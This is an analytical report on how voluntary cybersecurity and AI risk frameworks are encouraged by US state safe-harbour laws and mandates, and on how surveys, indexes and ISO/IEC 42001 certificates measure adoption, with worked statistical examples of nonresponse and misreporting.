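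Ohio's legislators addressed two of the obstacles GAO identified. The right scale for a programme depends partly on the size and resources of the business, so a small firm doesn't need a programme as extensive as a bank's. A business already subject to certain federal laws can conform to those instead. For example, a hospital can rely on the security requirements of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act if it meets all of them.

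The law's weak point is that conformance can be hard to prove. The chapter's definition of reasonable conformance is circular, since a programme reasonably conforms if it reasonably conforms to the current version of a listed document. An auditor's certificate might help a company prove conformity with ISO/IEC 27001, but Vorys warned that conformity with NIST's framework might be hard to prove because the framework has no standard certification process. Ohio doesn't require an outside audit, so a company would have to argue its case in court after the breach.

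As the law is worded, a company must comply with its own programme as well as have one, so it could not succeed with written policies that its staff ignored. A company with gaps like those that SolarWinds recorded for 2019 would have trouble showing that it complied. But a plaintiff would need access to the company's internal records to expose those gaps.

Ohio does not ask businesses to register or report that they rely on the law, so the state has no list it could use to count how many adopted a framework because of it.

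### The narrow NIST clause in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage suicide or unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can sue under its AI provisions, though licensing agencies have a minor role. A person who receives notice of a violation has 60 days to cure it. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that the court finds incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues.

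A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Whether or not it follows a framework, it also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback from someone else, through testing (including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), or by following a state agency's guidelines.

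Law firms describe this clause differently. Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with the NIST framework as if it were a protection by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* ties it to a violation that the company finds through a risk review. The clause's text supports the second reading, so it would not protect a company that followed NIST's profile perfectly but learned of its violation from the attorney general.

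Texas law gives developers little incentive to adopt a framework. A developer that finds a problem by testing gets the same protection without adopting one. Texas courts also presume that every defendant used reasonable care until the attorney general shows otherwise, whether or not the defendant uses a framework. The "substantially complies" test is also awkward to apply to a profile made up of suggestions.

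### Colorado's repealed AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave frameworks a much larger role. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination by these systems, and to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, the sensitivity of its data, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of these duties if they met further conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

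The Act paired these duties with two protections. In a case brought by the attorney general, a court would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if it had complied with its duties under the Act, although the attorney general could rebut this. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, describes the second protection, an affirmative defence. A company had to discover and cure a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise comply with a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001, both of which the Act named. Unlike Colorado's Act, Texas law does not require a company that finds its violation through testing to comply with a framework as well.

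No company ever used these protections. Colorado replaced the law before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. When it was signed, a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still have delayed its start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

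The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* kept much of what a consumer would notice:

- Deployers must tell people when they use an automated system to influence an important decision about them.
- After an adverse decision, they must explain the system's role within 30 days.
- People can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.
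- Developers must give deployers documents on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.
- The attorney general still enforces the law, normally after giving the company 60 days to cure a violation.

Colorado's new law removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and the references to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001. It also states that compliance with it is not a defence to a breach of any other law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the loss of the affirmative defences as less significant than it appears. That seems reasonable, because the law also removes the main duty that a company could have been accused of breaching. But a company that adopted NIST's framework mainly for the legal protection never received it.

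### What a safe harbour is worth to a firm

A simple model shows when such a law would change a decision. The figures here are hypothetical and cover one year. A firm adopts a framework when

B + qD > C

where B is the added business that adoption brings, q is the chance of a claim, D is the liability that the safe harbour would avoid, and C is the cost of adoption.

Suppose that B is $120,000 and C is $200,000. Without a safe harbour, the firm would lose $80,000 by adopting, so it doesn't. If a law like Ohio's protects it from a $5 million claim that has a 2% chance of arising, qD is $100,000 and the total benefit rises to $220,000. The firm would then gain $20,000 by adopting, so it does.

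The result is sensitive to q. The firm breaks even when q is 1.6%, so a manager who put the chance of a claim at 1.5% would decide against adoption. The result also depends on the size of the liability. If the firm's only exposure were a single penalty of $200,000, the maximum in Texas for one incurable violation, qD would be $4,000 and the safe harbour would make no difference.

In the model so far, the firm does the work properly. Suppose instead that it can buy a set of template policies for $40,000 and change nothing else.

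| Choice | B | qD | C | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme, no safe harbour | $120,000 | $0 | $200,000 | −$80,000 |
| Full programme, safe harbour | $120,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Templates that satisfy courts and customers | $120,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $180,000 |
| Templates that satisfy courts only | $0 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

If courts accept the templates, the firm does better using them than carrying out the full programme, even if customers realise the templates aren't evidence of better security and buy nothing extra. Weak proof requirements therefore reward firms for producing the cheapest paperwork that qualifies. More firms in the state would claim to follow a framework, but their security would be much the same as before.

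A strict legal test would not be enough in a market where customers are satisfied with templates, and customers would have to check too. The firm would gain $80,000 from templates in that market even if every court rejected them. If customers reject the templates and a court accepts them with probability p, the firm gains $100,000p − $40,000, which exceeds $20,000 only when p is above 60%.

Checking also costs money. If the law required an outside audit that cost $30,000, the honest firm's costs would rise to $230,000 and it would no longer adopt the framework. Legislators have to choose between a test so loose that it rewards templates and one so expensive that it drives away the firms they want to attract. Ohio's law requires no audit but includes a duty to comply with the written programme, which keeps adoption cheap and leaves plaintiffs to check compliance.

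The inequality leaves out the losses a firm avoids when its safeguards prevent a breach, which ought to be the best reason for adoption. In the example, the full programme would have to reduce the firm's expected losses by more than $160,000 a year to be a better financial choice than templates that satisfied everyone. The inequality also leaves out losses to other people, which the firm has no financial reason to count unless those people can sue.

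### Preparing for later regulation

Some organisations adopt a framework because they expect a law to require something similar. They do not yet have to demonstrate compliance to anyone, but they hope that adopting early will save money and trouble once the law applies. Regulators can encourage this without passing a rule. In 2013, for example, President Obama ordered agencies to consider whether they could base requirements on the Cybersecurity Framework.

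The strength of this motive depends on whether and when the law takes effect. A Colorado deployer that began preparing in 2024 saw the state drop its requirement for a risk management programme two years later. In the European Union, most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Dhiman reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The content of these duties has changed little, so early preparation was not wasted, but companies that waited delayed the expense.

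Preparation may also not be enough to meet the eventual legal duty. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly regulates particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. Dhiman warns that legal conformity and voluntary certification are not interchangeable. A certified company would probably find its records useful, but it would still have to show that each high-risk system met the Act's requirements.

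Companies that have already adopted a framework have a reason to defend it. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the core of NIST's AI framework as it prepared changes. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they called it a valuable tool for companies that had "invested heavily in implementing it". This suggests that at least some of their members use the framework, though an association that prefers voluntary rules also has reason to stress how well they work.

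### When "voluntary" stops being accurate

*Executive Order 13800* (2017) made the previously voluntary Cybersecurity Framework mandatory for US federal agencies. Each agency head had 90 days to report the risks the agency had chosen to accept, including known weaknesses it had not fixed, and to describe a plan for implementing the framework. The Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office then had to judge whether those choices were adequate.

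The order required agencies to use the framework but did not define what counted as use. Officials at the General Services Administration said that each agency could decide how to adopt it, FedScoop reported. In 2019, GAO's *Cybersecurity Risk Management* found that agencies had not fully established the elements of a risk management programme, and it made 57 recommendations to 23 agencies. Because the order applied to all of them, a count of adopters would have come close to 100% despite the gaps GAO was finding.

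A fair test of whether a framework is voluntary is what happens to an organisation that declines it, and whether that organisation has a realistic alternative. An Ohio retailer without a written cybersecurity programme gives up a possible defence in court but can keep trading, so its choice is voluntary. A software company can decline the Defense Department's terms and sell to banks instead, but a maker of submarine parts may have no other buyer. In that case the requirements are compulsory in practice, even though the company signed the contract freely. Colorado's original law would have let a deployer choose between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but would still have required it to have a risk management programme.

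A framework would become less voluntary if courts used it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, as Akin Gump expected them to do with NIST's AI guidance. A company that ignored the framework could then lose a negligence case.

### Inducements or mandates

The first argument for inducements is that organisations differ widely. The associations that wrote to the Commerce Department praised NIST's AI framework for being flexible and giving everyone a common language across jurisdictions. A mandate also doesn't create skilled staff. A small water utility that has no one to spare for improving its security will still have no one when the work becomes compulsory, and it may spend its limited time on forms. Organisations can also admit their gaps more freely under an inducement, because a company that rated its access controls as poor under a mandate would be giving the regulator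 evidence against itself.

The case for mandates rests on the harm to other people that a firm leaves out of its calculation. SolarWinds' weaknesses exposed thousands of its customers, and a power company's weaknesses could leave a whole city without electricity. Such firms may sensibly decline an inducement that covers only their own costs and benefits. Inducements also tend to attract organisations that were already close to adopting, because they need the least persuasion. A company whose managers have other priorities can decline, and it may well be the one that other people are most worried about. A mandate can also require companies to report. The Treasury told GAO that it had no authority to make financial companies share data on their use of the framework.

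The experience of the federal agencies weakens the argument for ordering organisations to "use" a flexible framework. Such an order leaves each organisation to decide what "use" means, and adds a legal duty without much certainty about the result. The security directives for pipeline operators are more promising because they require specific actions that an inspector can check.

Good advice and a modest inducement seem sufficient where a failure would mainly hurt the organisation itself. If it would hurt many people who have no contract with the organisation and little chance of compensation, there is a strong case for making a short list of specific safeguards compulsory and leaving the rest of the framework voluntary. The list has to be short enough for a small operator to carry out and for a regulator to inspect, or organisations will produce the same template policies as they would under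 a loose safe harbour.

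## How surveys count the organisations that use a framework

Eight years after NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework, the US government still had no figure for its use in 13 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Agencies and market researchers have mostly had to ask companies directly, and many don't respond.

### What the lead agencies found

By February 2018, none of the nine lead agencies had measured use in its sectors. The sector coordinating councils, through which companies deal with the government, had no measures either. GAO explained that the councils generally do not collect such details from companies. A trade association and some universities had tried to measure use in certain sectors, but none of them produced a figure for a whole sector.

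By February 2020, two agencies had methods for determining adoption and two more had begun to develop them. For its report that month, GAO also interviewed 12 organisations in six sectors, and all 12 used the framework fully or in part. GAO had picked them from lists of users it requested from industry bodies, so the interviews could show how organisations apply the framework but not how common its use is.

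GAO reported that by November 2021, agencies had determined adoption in three sectors, taken first steps toward doing so in four, and taken no steps in the other nine. The table shows why GAO described the three successes as covering "certain entities" in each sector.

| Sector | What the agency counted | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry | Contracts with a clause requiring NIST's Special Publication 800-171 | About 95% by June 2020, leaving out off-the-shelf products | A clause records a promise, not the work |
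| Government facilities | Risk reports that federal agencies had to file | 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk in May 2018, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework | State and local bodies filed no such reports |
| Water | Utilities in a free assessment programme | 146 of 264 eligible utilities by October 2021 | Utilities chose whether to take part |
| Energy | Toolkit downloads, and a poll sent to 145 experts at 77 companies | 1,940 organisations downloaded the toolkit; 71% of those polled reported using the framework | Some companies had several experts in the poll |
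| Information technology | A survey of small and medium-sized businesses | 63 of 100 used the framework | Very few answers per sector |
| Transport | A survey sent through industry councils and federal contacts | 857 responses | The agencies had not finished analysing them |
| Food and agriculture | A request to about 350 representatives | Too few answers to be useful | Almost nobody replied |

The 95% figure for defence contracts is the highest in the table, but it shows only that the department put the clause in its contracts. In July 2019 the department's inspector general had reported that the department did not always consistently track whether contractors carried out the requirements.

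GAO gives 146 as both the number of water utilities that had adopted the framework and the number that had completed a first assessment and two follow-ups. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore appears to have counted every utility that finished this assessment programme as an adopter. At their first assessment, these utilities reported carrying out 38% of the activities the agency asked about.

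The adoption rate in the energy poll depends on who counts as a user. Of those polled, 59% said they used both the framework and the Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, 12% used only the framework, and 23% used only the department's model. The department had mapped its model to the framework, so a company in the last group might be doing much of what the framework describes. Counting that group as users raises the adoption rate from 71% to 94%.

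The information technology survey came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which hoped to learn about all eight sectors that the department leads alone. Each sector contains thousands of businesses, but none had more than 40 respondents. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and these samples were not random because businesses chose whether to answer.

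The transport survey got many more responses, 857. But the agencies sent it to the leaders of ten industry councils and dozens of federal contacts, who presumably passed it on. Unless someone recorded how many organisations received it, nobody can calculate the response rate.

### The reasons for not measuring

Agencies mostly explained that companies do not have to report on a voluntary framework. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services said COVID-19 and a rise in ransomware attacks had stretched their resources and drawn attention away from the question. Treasury officials doubted that financial companies would implement the framework unless their regulators required it.

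GAO also listed, as challenges in determining adoption, the four obstacles it had recorded in 2018, such as shortages of money and skills. These are mainly reasons why organisations don't adopt the framework. A water utility without a security specialist can still tell an agency that it doesn't use the framework, although it may not have time to fill in a questionnaire.

GAO accepted that the challenges were real but kept pressing the agencies. It pointed out that the transport agencies had collected hundreds of responses to a voluntary survey.

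### Where GAO's recommendations stand

In 2018 GAO recommended that each of the nine lead agencies develop methods for determining the level and type of adoption. As of December 2025, GAO listed six of the nine recommendations as implemented, two as partially addressed and one, to the Treasury, as open. Its latest entries on the three unfinished recommendations date from February and March 2024, so those agencies may have done more since.

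The two partially addressed recommendations went to the Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services, which share responsibility for food and agriculture. The departments sent several more requests for information, but no private company or association answered the questions about plans to adopt the framework.

GAO can mark a recommendation "implemented" without the agency knowing what percentage of its sector uses the framework. It closed the recommendation to the Department of Energy after the department and a contractor identified strengths and weaknesses in how the sector applied the framework and the department's own model. It closed the one to Homeland Security after CISA began measuring adoption of its own cybersecurity performance goals, which align with practices in the framework. CISA may learn more about security by asking about specific goals, but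 this doesn't count framework users.

In April 2023 the health department published an analysis of an outside organisation's survey of hospitals, which comes closer to what GAO asked for. The analysis covers the type of adoption as well as the level, because it examined how far hospitals had adopted each of the framework's functions and their subcategories, but it includes only the hospitals that responded.

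### The estimate that 30% of US organisations use the framework

Market researchers produced percentages much sooner than the government did. In February 2016, NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* reported that 30% of US organisations were using the framework and that the share would reach 50% by 2020. NIST credited both figures to Gartner, an information technology research company.

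NIST presented the 30% as a current figure, but did not report which organisations Gartner had asked or what counted as use. The United States has around six million businesses with employees, so taken literally, the figure would mean nearly two million users of a two-year-old document. Gartner more likely meant a narrower group, such as organisations large enough to employ security staff.

Other publications repeated the numbers, sometimes with small changes. *The Future of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credited both to Gartner by way of NIST. The trade magazine FCW (2017) dated the 30% to 2015 and raised the forecast to "more than 50 percent". The security software company Tanium wrote in *The Increasing Popularity of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* that over 30% had adopted the framework "or some portion of it". All of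 these figures appear to come from Gartner rather than from separate studies. The 50% was a forecast made years in advance, so it is not evidence of how many organisations used the framework in 2020.

A 2016 survey by the research company Dimensional Research is easier to judge. Tenable, which sells security software, paid for it, and Tenable's *Trends in Security Framework Adoption* gives the sample as 338 information technology and security professionals in the United States. Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* puts use of the framework among them at 29%. This figure was measured, but only among people who work in the field and agreed to take part. IAPP also reported a projection from this survey that adoption might reach 43% by the end of 2016, which presumably added the organisations that planned to adopt the framework.

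In Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption Linked to Higher Security Confidence* (2016), 64% of respondents whose organisations used the framework said they had implemented some, but not all, of NIST's recommended controls. That figure is based on only about 98 respondents (29% of 338), so it has a margin of error of roughly ten points, even before accounting for any bias in who responded. The question is also ambiguous, because the framework itself contains no controls. One respondent may have been thinking of the framework's subcategories and another of the hundreds of controls in Special Publication 800-53.

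The near match between 29% and Gartner's 30% is weak support for either number, because without Gartner's method nobody can tell whether the two figures measure the same thing.

### How the Australian index works

The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), by the market research company Fifth Quadrant, is a more detailed survey of AI practices. The government's National AI Centre sponsored it. Between 2 April and 5 May 2025, 418 people from a commercial online panel answered the 15-minute survey. All of them made decisions about AI strategy in Australian organisations with at least 20 employees. Their organisations were all using AI or introducing it, so the results do not describe Australian organisations in general.

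Fifth Quadrant asked about 45 practices and matched them to the ten guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It also sorted them into five dimensions: accountability and oversight (13 practices), safety and resilience (11), transparency (8), fairness (7), and explainability and contestability (6). A practice earns two points if the organisation has implemented it, one if the organisation plans to, and none otherwise. Fifth Quadrant then scales each dimension to 20 points, so the total is out of 100:

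Score = sum over the five dimensions of 20 × (2I + P) / 2N

Here, I is the number of practices implemented in a dimension, P is the number planned, and N is the number Fifth Quadrant asked about.

The scaling gives a practice more weight when its dimension contains fewer practices. Implementing one of the six practices in explainability and contestability adds 3.3 points to the score, while implementing one of the 13 in accountability and oversight adds 1.5. An organisation could therefore raise its score with the fewest new practices by starting with the smallest dimensions.

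Credit for plans has a larger effect. An organisation that had implemented none of the 45 practices but planned all of them would score 50 and fall in the group that Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

The mean score was 43. The table shows the four groups.

| Group | Score | Share of respondents | Average number of practices implemented | Share with any AI standard or guideline in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
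| Emerging | 0–24 | 17% | 4–5 | 81% |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 11–12 | 96% |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 23% | 18–19 | 97% |
| Leading | 70–100 | 12% | 32–33 | 100% |

The average respondent's organisation had implemented about 14 of the 45 practices, or 32%. Without credit for plans, the mean score would therefore be closer to 32 than 43. The most common practice, at 49%, was comprehensively documenting how the organisation developed its AI. The least common, at 21%, was checking a vendor's claims about the performance of a model whose workings the buyer cannot fully see. This gap matters because two-thirds of the organisations used AI from outside vendors.

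The previous year's mean was 44, but a fall of one point is too small to show a real change. The differences between the four groups imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of at least 19 points, so two random samples of this size could easily differ by two points by chance. Fifth Quadrant also added practices to the 2025 survey to match the guardrails.

The sample probably makes Australian organisations look somewhat better than they are. Organisations with at least 1,000 employees made up 26% of it, surely far more than their share of organisations with 20 or more employees. They scored 47 on average, while those with 20 to 99 employees scored 40. Fifth Quadrant describes no weighting to correct for this. According to the National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026), it does use weights for industry, state and number of employees in another survey, which covers at least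 400 small and medium-sized businesses a month. Similar weighting would probably bring the index's mean closer to 40.

### Naming a standard and carrying out its practices

Organisations surveyed for the index also reported which AI standards and guidelines they had "in place". Australia's AI Ethics Principles were the most common, at 46%, followed by organisations' own guidelines, at 43%. Roughly a third named ISO's standard for AI management systems, and roughly a third named the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. About 17% named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Only 6% had none in place.

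These answers are hard to reconcile with the answers about practices. In the Emerging group, 81% had some standard or guideline in place, although the group had implemented only four or five practices on average. Fully adopting the Voluntary AI Safety Standard means adopting all ten guardrails, which Fifth Quadrant translated into 45 practices. Only 21% of respondents had implemented the least common practice, so at most 21% can have implemented all 45. The list of practices is Fifth Quadrant's own interpretation of the guardrails, so this doesn't prove that anyone answered falsely. But many of those who named the standard must have meant that they used it in part or as a guide.

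Respondents also rated their organisation's performance on nine of the ten guardrails. Fifth Quadrant compared the share who gave a rating of at least 8 out of 10 with the share who had implemented a related practice. The widest gap was in human oversight, where 58% gave a high rating but only 23% had oversight measures suited to a self-learning or autonomous system.

The size of that gap depends on which practice Fifth Quadrant compared with the rating. The rating question was about mechanisms for human control or intervention. Another practice under the same guardrail, a mechanism that lets people intervene in critical AI decisions, fits that question better, and 37% had implemented it. Using that practice reduces the gap from 35 points to 21. Fifth Quadrant's second-widest gap, 33 points for testing and monitoring, is hard to reproduce. Fifth Quadrant compares high ratings of 54% and 56%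 with implementation of 34% and 31%, which gives gaps of 20 and 25 points.

Fifth Quadrant found that confidence was higher than implementation for every guardrail it compared. The true gap may be wider, because respondents reported their own practices and nobody checked their answers.

As of June 2026, the web page for Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) showed no later edition, but the company has published results from an online version that any organisation can use to assess itself. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that nearly 250 organisations that had done so averaged 44. Because 44 is close to 43, Fifth Quadrant believes the figure is a fair measure of the country as a whole.

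That conclusion is too strong, because the two groups differ in most other ways. In the online group, 31% were Emerging and 21% were Leading, compared with 17% and 12% in the panel. In the online group, 53% had engaged their business leaders on responsible AI, compared with 28% of the panel, but a smaller share had reviewed their data and algorithms for bias. The online group rated their own ability at 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 for the panel. Neither group is a random sample, and averages from such different groups can match by coincidence.

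### Surveys that ask about AI policies

Other surveys use broader questions. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports a poll by ISACA, a professional association whose members work in fields such as information technology audit and security. In the poll, 38% of respondents said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Another 30% reported a limited policy, and 25% reported no active policy.

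Having an AI policy is very different from using a framework. A one-page rule that forbids staff to paste customer records into a chatbot is an AI policy, but a company can write one without identifying, measuring or managing most of its AI risks. A company that uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework probably has a policy, since the framework's Govern function calls for policies. The share of companies with an AI policy might therefore be a rough upper limit on the share that uses the framework, but it doesn't show how much lower the true figure is.

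The poll also gives a reason to be careful with any survey that relies on one person per organisation. ISACA's respondents work in audit, governance and security, yet 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Some of them may also be guessing about the policy.

The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026), 43% had not implemented a formal framework for managing AI risk. The other 57% could include companies that wrote their own framework or adopted a published one other than NIST's, so the survey doesn't show how many use NIST's.

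The share of organisations with nothing in place is 6% in the Australian index, 25% in ISACA's poll and 43% in Gallagher's survey. The surveys reached different people in different countries, but the wording alone could explain much of the spread. An organisation with a short list of AI guidelines would count as having something "in place" in the Australian index and perhaps a limited policy in ISACA's poll, but no formal risk management framework in Gallagher's survey.

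None of these surveys gives a representative figure for use of the AI Risk Management Framework. The closest is the 17% in the Australian index, which can't be applied to the United States because it comes from an online panel of organisations that already use AI or are introducing it, in a country with its own voluntary standard.

### Hypothetical example: most organisations do not respond

Suppose an agency sends a survey to 1,000 organisations and 200 reply. Of these, 120 (60%) report using a framework. Assume for now that all 200 answer correctly.

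If an agency surveys 1,000 organisations and 120 of the 200 that respond say they use the framework, the true share of users among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 800 use it, to 92%, if all of them do. In general, with a response rate r and a reported share p, the true share lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). The range here is 80 points wide because 80% of the organisations did not respond, and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. A headline of "60% use the framework" is accurate only if the organisations that did not respond use it at the same rate as those that did.

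That is often unlikely, because a company that uses a framework has more to say and less to be embarrassed about than one that doesn't. The agency could instead assume that the rate of use among the silent organisations is between half the respondents' rate and the full rate, or 30% to 60%. The true share would then lie between 36% and 60%. This range is much more useful, but it depends on the assumption being right.

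A follow-up study would be better. If the agency telephoned a random sample of 80 of the 800 silent organisations until all of them answered, and 20 turned out to be users, it could estimate that 25% of the silent organisations use the framework. The estimate for all 1,000 would then be 12% + 0.8 × 25%, or 32%, about half the headline figure. With a sample of only 80, the estimate would still be uncertain by several percentage points.

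### Hypothetical example: some answers are wrong

Now suppose that everyone responds and 41% say they use the framework, but some answers are wrong. Of the real users, 90% answer yes, and the rest answer no because they don't know that a colleague uses it. Of the non-users, 80% answer no. The other 20% answer yes, perhaps because they confuse the framework with another NIST document or think they should be using it.

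The corrected share is

(0.41 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 organisations whether they use a framework, and 300 of them do. If 90% of users and 20% of non-users say yes, the survey counts 270 users and 140 non-users, so about a third of the 410 claims are false. The survey overstates use because there are many more non-users than users, and even a modest error rate among non-users produces many false claims.

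The result depends heavily on the error rates. The corrected share would be 39% if 90% of non-users answered correctly, but 18% if only 70% did. To get a result it can trust, an agency therefore has to check some of the claims itself rather than use an error rate from another survey.

Surveys usually have both problems. If only 20% of organisations responded and 41% of those claimed to use the framework, the corrected share of respondents using it would be 30%, but the share of all organisations could still be anywhere from 6% to 86%, depending on how many non-respondents use it.

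### A survey that would measure level and type

A good survey of which organisations use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would need the features below. The details are for US companies, but the design would also suit surveys of the Cybersecurity Framework or the Australian guidance.

| Part of the survey | Specification | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Population | US companies with at least 20 employees that develop or use AI, with a published definition of each term | Percentages with no clear group behind them |
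| Sample | Random selection from a business register, within groups by size and industry | Panels and lists of known users |
| Respondent | One answer per company, from the person responsible for AI risk, who can consult colleagues and answer "don't know" | Guesses, and several answers from one company |
| Level | "Which of these documents has your company used in the past 12 months to manage AI risk?", with the list in random order | Leading questions, and plans counted as use |
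| False claims | One invented framework in the list | Respondents who tick everything |
| Type | Separate questions on the outcomes assessed, the AI systems covered and the date of the last assessment | "Use" that could mean anything |
| Checks | Confidential review of documents from 100 companies that claim use and 100 that do not | Unknown error rates |
| Non-response | Repeated calls to a random group of companies that did not answer | The range from 12% to 92% |

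The researchers would sort users by their answers instead of asking them to choose a label. A company that borrows the framework's terms but has never assessed itself against the outcomes would count as using it only as vocabulary. One that has assessed only some outcomes, or only some of its AI systems, would count as a partial user. A full user would have considered every outcome for all its AI systems, decided which ones apply, and recorded what it will do about the gaps. Full use could not require achieving every outcome, because NIST lets each organisation choose among them, so a company with serious weaknesses could still be a full user.

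The document review would let researchers correct the survey result without assuming error rates. If the documents confirmed 66% of the claims of use and showed that 5% of the companies that denied use were in fact users, a claimed adoption rate of 41% would become 0.41 × 66% + 0.59 × 5%, or again about 30%. Companies might refuse to show their documents to an agency that could regulate them, so a university or a statistics office would be a better choice to run the review.

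Measuring how fully companies use a framework takes a much larger sample than measuring how many use it. About 385 random responses are enough to estimate the share of companies that use it to within five percentage points. But if 17% of companies used the framework, only about 65 responses would come from users, and the share of users that had adopted it fully would be uncertain by 12 points either way. Estimating that share to within five points would take about 2,260 responses. Researchers could keep the cost down by asking every company whether it uses the framework and sending the longer questions only to those that say they do.

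Survey publishers should release the questionnaire, the response rate, and the results before and after correction. Alongside the share of companies that use the framework, they should report the share of employees who work for those companies. A bank that screens millions of loan applications and a 20-person design studio each count as one company, although far more people depend on how the bank manages its AI.

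## Certificates, registers and company reports as evidence of adoption

The accuracy of survey answers depends on the respondent's knowledge and honesty. Outsiders can look up certificates and published company reports, and a certificate also means that an auditor has examined the organisation. The main certificate in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

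### How an organisation gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The organisation first chooses what the certificate will cover, which might be the whole company, one office or the team behind one product. It also records which of the standard's controls it has chosen in a statement of applicability. It then hires a certification body, usually a private company that sells audits.

Certification bodies must themselves follow ISO standards. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, includes many of the rules. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents, such as the AI policy and the risk assessments, and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2, when they check whether staff do what the documents describe. For example, if the policy requires a manager to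 approve each model before release, an auditor might pick five recent releases and ask to see the approvals.

The organisation must address any nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit within 12 months of the decision and again the following year, and the organisation needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Between visits, it must report major changes to its management system. A new version of a model might not count as a major change if the same team developed it under the same procedures.

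An accreditation body supervises certification bodies by checking their procedures and watching their auditors at work. In Canada, this body is the Standards Council of Canada. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports that the Council has accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, MHM Advisory. The Council does not repeat the audit of every organisation that MHM Advisory certifies, so a customer who relies on one of these certificates is trusting that the auditors examined the right records and that the Council supervised them closely enough.

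### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Each auditor must have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. In the past five years, they must also have spent at least ten days auditing other management systems or completed three such audits. The team together must understand the technology and business it is examining, so a hospital's image-recognition system and a bank's fraud detector would need different teams.

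One year of experience with AI is not much for judging a developer of advanced models. Audit team leaders normally need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 at the latest, three information security audits can count instead. Some concession was probably unavoidable, because ISO/IEC 42001 was only 19 months old at the time and few people could have audited three organisations against it.

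The rules on independence are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits under any name, recommend specific solutions to the problems it finds, or outsource the audit. But the client chooses the certification body and pays its fees, so a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one. A binding annex on audit time stops certification bodies from competing for clients by offering ever shorter audits.

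Before the audit, the client must say whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without this material, and must not go ahead if it can't. A developer could therefore get a certificate without showing the auditors its source code, if the certification body considered the other evidence sufficient.

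### What IBM's certificate covers

In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist describe a certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite language models, which anyone can download and adapt. Schellman, an accredited certification body, carried out the audit. IBM completed the process in under three months, and the auditors recorded no nonconformities.

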